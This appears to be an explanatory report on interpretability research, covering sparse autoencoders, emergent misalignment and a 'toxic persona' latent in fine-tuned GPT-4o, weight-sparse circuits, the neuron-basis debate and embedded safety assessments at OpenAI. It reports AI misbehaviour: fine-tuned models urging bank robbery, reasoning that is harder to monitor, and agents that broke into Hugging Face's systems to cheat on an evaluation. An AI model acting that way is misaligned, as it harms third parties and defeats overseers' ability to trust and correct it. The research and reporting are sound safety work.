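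More latents generally improved all these results. The best number of active latents, $k$, was less clear, because raising it made the token-pattern explanations worse but improved the other two measures up to a point.

In GPT-4, the team found a latent for phrases about things being flawed, others that responded to the same concept in several languages, and some for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. When they forced a profanity latent in GPT-2 small to negative values, the model swore much less. But many latents, especially in GPT-4, had no clear meaning.

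The fourth measure showed the main shortfall. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at that one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A more common way of scoring the same test gives this autoencoder 98.2 percent, because it compares the damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing them harms the model so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

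OpenAI said a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. Even such a map would cover only one point in the model, and researchers would still have to work out how the model computes those features and uses them.

### Random networks and practical tests

Sparse autoencoders became the field's main tool, and other researchers began testing whether good interpretability scores meant anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so its latents should have been harder to explain. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, although the random versions scored noticeably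 lower in the smallest.

A random network still carries information about which word it received, so a latent can fire on one particular word, and an explanation that names the word will be correct. Latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. So the trained networks did contain something more abstract, but the explanation scores didn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues stress that their result is about the scores and does not show that autoencoders fail on real models.

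Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. They fixed the encoder or decoder directions at random values in some autoencoders, and in others let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start. Fully trained autoencoders were barely better on two measures, scoring 0.90 against 0.87 for interpretability and 0.72 against 0.69 for picking out known concepts with a few latents. The restricted versions were slightly better at targeted edits to the model's knowledge, at 0.73 to 0.72. The limited-movement version still had plenty of room to learn, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees.

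The same researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four designs they tried found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while accounting for 71 percent of the variation in the data. OpenAI's TopK design found the most, 43 percent, and the features it missed were mostly rare. That would be a serious weakness in a search for dangerous features if those are also rare.

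In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an attempt to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). They expected a detector built on a few meaningful latents to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. But the probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar data. Single latents couldn't fit the training examples, and detectors using about 20 latents fit them but did worse than the probe on the new data. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse, by 0.048 with the original autoencoders, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

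The latents did help the team discover that only the harmless examples contained questions, a flaw that any detector could have relied on. The team fixed it before making the comparison. Even so, Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of research on improving autoencoders, citing the result of the comparison along with disappointing ones from other groups.

Sam Marks, who had worked on sparse autoencoders, objected that this was a poor test. Even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into understandable parts might not produce a better detector, because a rule built from a few concepts won't necessarily generalize best. When a researcher already has labeled examples, a linear probe is hard to beat. Marks thought interpretability had more to offer when nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem, as when trying to distinguish a model that reports what it believes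 from one that reports what people want to hear. Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers, replied that the decision had never rested on this test alone. He argued that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them.

Their views were closer than this suggests. Marks agreed that anyone who had expected a complete and accurate account of a model's workings should be disappointed. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called autoencoders a powerful tool for discovering things nobody was looking for, and recommended building a dataset when the target is already known. The DeepMind team also regretted spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity instead of testing autoencoders on practical tasks.

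Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) raised a more basic challenge by questioning the move away from neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as autoencoders do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. If that holds widely, researchers may not need a second network, such as an autoencoder, to trace circuits.

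### The end of the team

In mid-May 2024, three weeks before the GPT-4 results appeared, Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other. OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI described this as integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and said the change had begun weeks earlier.

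Leike publicly gave a different account. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them added that OpenAI had never specified how to count the 20 percent. It might have meant 5 percent a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. Under the second interpretation, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise, but it disbanded the team before the larger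 share was due.

Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Five said the shortage then got worse, though another said it had existed from the beginning.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing the models OpenAI was developing more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

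The paper came out in June and credited the "Superalignment Interpretability team", which no longer existed. The researchers thanked Leike and Sutskever for creating the conditions for the work, and David Farhi for supporting it after the two left. They also wrote that they had lacked the compute to finish training the 16-million-latent autoencoder, but did not say whether this was related to the disputed pledge.

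More people left that summer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, named Jeff Wu and Steven Bills, who had both worked on the neuron explanations, among those who left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people working on the long-term risks of advanced AI remained. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed Wu at Anthropic and William Saunders, who had devised the explanation score, at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to study misbehavior in models.

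## OpenAI's interpretability work after the superalignment team

OpenAI continued its interpretability research after it disbanded the superalignment team, with some of the same researchers. In June 2025, Dan Mossing, who had helped explain GPT-2's neurons, and Tom Dupré la Tour, who had worked on GPT-4's autoencoders, published a study of how models turn malicious. In November, Mossing and Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 autoencoder paper, were among six researchers who reported on language models designed to be easier to interpret.

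OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says the company wanted interpretability research to provide better oversight and early warning of unsafe behavior. It compares two approaches. The first is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI considered this already useful but brittle, since the written reasoning might stop being informative. The second, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the model's computation. It had been less useful so far, but it depends on fewer assumptions. Some evidence for the concern about chains of thought came in 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions this finding in explaining why Anthropic also wants to look inside its models.

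### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The June study started from a finding by Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on insecure code was only one way to cause emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked every copy 44 unrelated questions. Every copy trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice,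 when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers had a similar effect. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written example. The researchers took this as a hint that the model already represented something like general bad behavior and that training only had to elicit it.

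To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran it on the model before and after fine-tuning, and computed how much each latent's average activation on the 44 questions had risen:

$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{before}}$$

A rise alone doesn't show that a latent causes anything. The researchers therefore took the 1,000 latents that had risen most and steered the model with each one, adding a multiple of its direction $d_j$ to the activations $x$ at every token:

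$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model toward whatever the latent represents, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away. The researchers kept $\alpha$ small enough that at most 10 percent of answers became incoherent, and found ten latents that strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest latent was number 10, numbered by its rank among the increases. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned copies away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

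This suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because that makes the training answers more likely. Strengthening those characters would also bring out their other traits. References to a "bad boy" persona appeared in some of the reasoning models' chains of thought.

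The latent also gave early warning of misalignment. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was bad, its activation had already risen substantially, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad data reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. This was a more encouraging use of autoencoders than Google DeepMind's earlier, disappointing attempt to detect harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues wrote that the project had raised their opinion of the method.

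They also pointed out that this was an easy case. They already knew what misbehavior to look for and had questions that brought it out, and the fine-tuning was short. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcastic latents were still in the top 100. But someone would have had to recognize them in that list, and the steering test still relied on questions chosen for the known problem. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1 percent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. Misbehavior from longer training might be harder to reverse.

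The researchers had found their latents by examining already misaligned models, which leaves some doubt about whether the persona came first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a persona representation before any misaligned model exists and comparing its effects with those of random controls, and concludes that the persona is a cause of the misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the autoencoder comparison on four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

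### Models with very few connections

The persona study found a direction that controls behavior, but it didn't trace how GPT-4o computes that direction or what later layers do with it. Wang and colleagues thought tracing this might require studying circuits, which is hard in an ordinary language model because each neuron connects to thousands of others.

The Clarity team had hoped to train networks that never developed superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried a version of this. They trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. After each ordinary training update $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix $W$, the algorithm keeps only the $m$ largest entries, ignoring sign:

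$$W \leftarrow \mathrm{Top}_m(W + \Delta W)$$

Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers $m$. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They divided the model into nodes, which are single neurons or single channels that carry one number between parts of the model. Each node $i$ has a switch $\tau_i$ that determines whether it keeps its activation $x_i$ or stays fixed at its average $\bar x_i$:

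$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second round of training adjusts the switches to reduce both task errors and the number of nodes left on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

The clearest result was for closing a string. In Python, text that opens with a single quotation mark must end with one, and likewise for double marks. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, combines the two:

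$$o = \sum_t \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_s e^{q k_s}}\; v_t$$

Here $k_t$ comes from the neuron that detects a quotation mark at token $t$, $v_t$ comes from the neuron that distinguishes double from single marks, and $q$ is a constant at the last token. As an invented example, suppose $q k_t$ is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^6/(e^6+4)$, or 99 percent, of the attention. If $v_t$ is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the output $o$ is 0.99 or −0.99, and the model closes the string with the matching mark.

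The model could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average value, but it did badly when only the circuit's nodes were removed. The circuit includes 9 of the 41 connections that its neurons and attention channels have, so it covers only part of what they do. Some nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the code.

One circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket, for a flat list, or two, for a nested one. The model estimates how deeply nested the list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. If the signal is 1 at each of two open brackets and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.02 after 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close a long enough nested list with only one bracket, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar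 ability. This is better evidence for the researchers' account of the circuit than a diagram would be, because they used the account to predict a mistake that nobody had known about.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues therefore ruled out using the method to build readable frontier models or to explain existing ones completely. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

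In a preliminary experiment, the researchers tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A similar edit to another behavior had a weaker effect. They suggested using bridges to study narrow but important behaviors, such as deception.

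It is uncertain how well this approach would work for harder tasks and more capable models. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day of work for each. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several nodes. The researchers acknowledged that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

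### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

Autoencoders and weight-sparse models are both responses to the belief that ordinary neurons are too mixed to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a former Clarity team member who had helped establish that belief, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition.

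That evidence included the circuit in which InceptionV1 appeared to spread a car feature over dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had found it in 2019 and assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from the mixture. Cammarata says that no later neuron does, that he never saw another such circuit, and that he knows of no other published example.

He blames InceptionV1's messy later layers on its design. When the team first studied the network, almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After he retrained it with newer design improvements, at the same size and on the same images, 99 to 100 percent of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would predict.

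Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures grow by small, reasonable steps. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

His main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He says the 2023 project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

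A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in InceptionV1 output zero or a positive number, but those in many newer language models multiply two weighted sums together, roughly

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot x)\,(w_2 \cdot x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth version of the cut-off at zero. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be too. The neuron then subtracts from the model's running total what it would otherwise have added. It can therefore do one job when positive and a different one when negative. Counted as a whole it has two meanings, but counted by poles it has one each.

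The two percentages thus count different things in different models, and they apply different standards. The 2023 project tested whether a short explanation could predict a neuron's activations, while the new audits judge whether a pole's activations belong together. Cammarata says his figure changes with how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing, and he warns against treating it as precise. The jump from 1.7 to 90 percent doesn't measure how much neurons themselves have improved.

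His colleagues at Goodfire supplied more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. Given a description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron.

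That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text. Even the faulty "days of the week" explanation from 2023 could pass that test, since random passages seldom mention the days it gets wrong. A harder test was to write new text from the description, and the new text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that have several meanings.

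Support also came from Anthropic's fellowship program, where Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for a question about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and for one about who wrote a Gospel (the apostle John). Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would look polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron can add a single concept, as the John neuron does, while responding to unrelated subjects. Changing a fact in the model also usually meant changing many neurons, although most of them were related to that fact.

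In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same two researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Google DeepMind had found much the same for autoencoder latents. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

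The most detailed challenge concerns Goodfire's claim that few neurons matter at a time. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
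| Smallest (270 million parameters) | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion parameters) | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

Someone following a large model's computation would therefore have more to read, even if every neuron were easy to interpret. Goodfire's 92.2 percent also left out a group of neurons that processes every token. With those included, its model needed about 12 percent of its active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the models had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. These results don't test whether 90 percent of poles have a single function, and inneratom-ai planned a separate study of that.

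In another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' unpublished designs, but expected at least some of the methods to carry over. Goodfire, which sells a platform for examining models, also has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI

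OpenAI will be able to try Goodfire's methods on its own models. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot program with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI and use the company's platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of problems and improve alignment. Their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

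This work doesn't have to depend on reading individual neurons. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a better score. It gives the example of a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation.

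OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with the company several times while OpenAI's staff tried to understand the summer's security breaches. Goodfire already had backing from Anthropic, and investors had valued it at $1.25 billion in the funding round described in its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly declined the offer because it thought it could be more valuable in another role.

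Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help with interpretability but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. He also objected that the program as a whole fell short of Altman's September promise that independent evaluators would get access like that of employees.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors could examine only narrow areas and that just two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which might have pointed them to problems they hadn't thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask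 to speak with employees who are not on the approved list.
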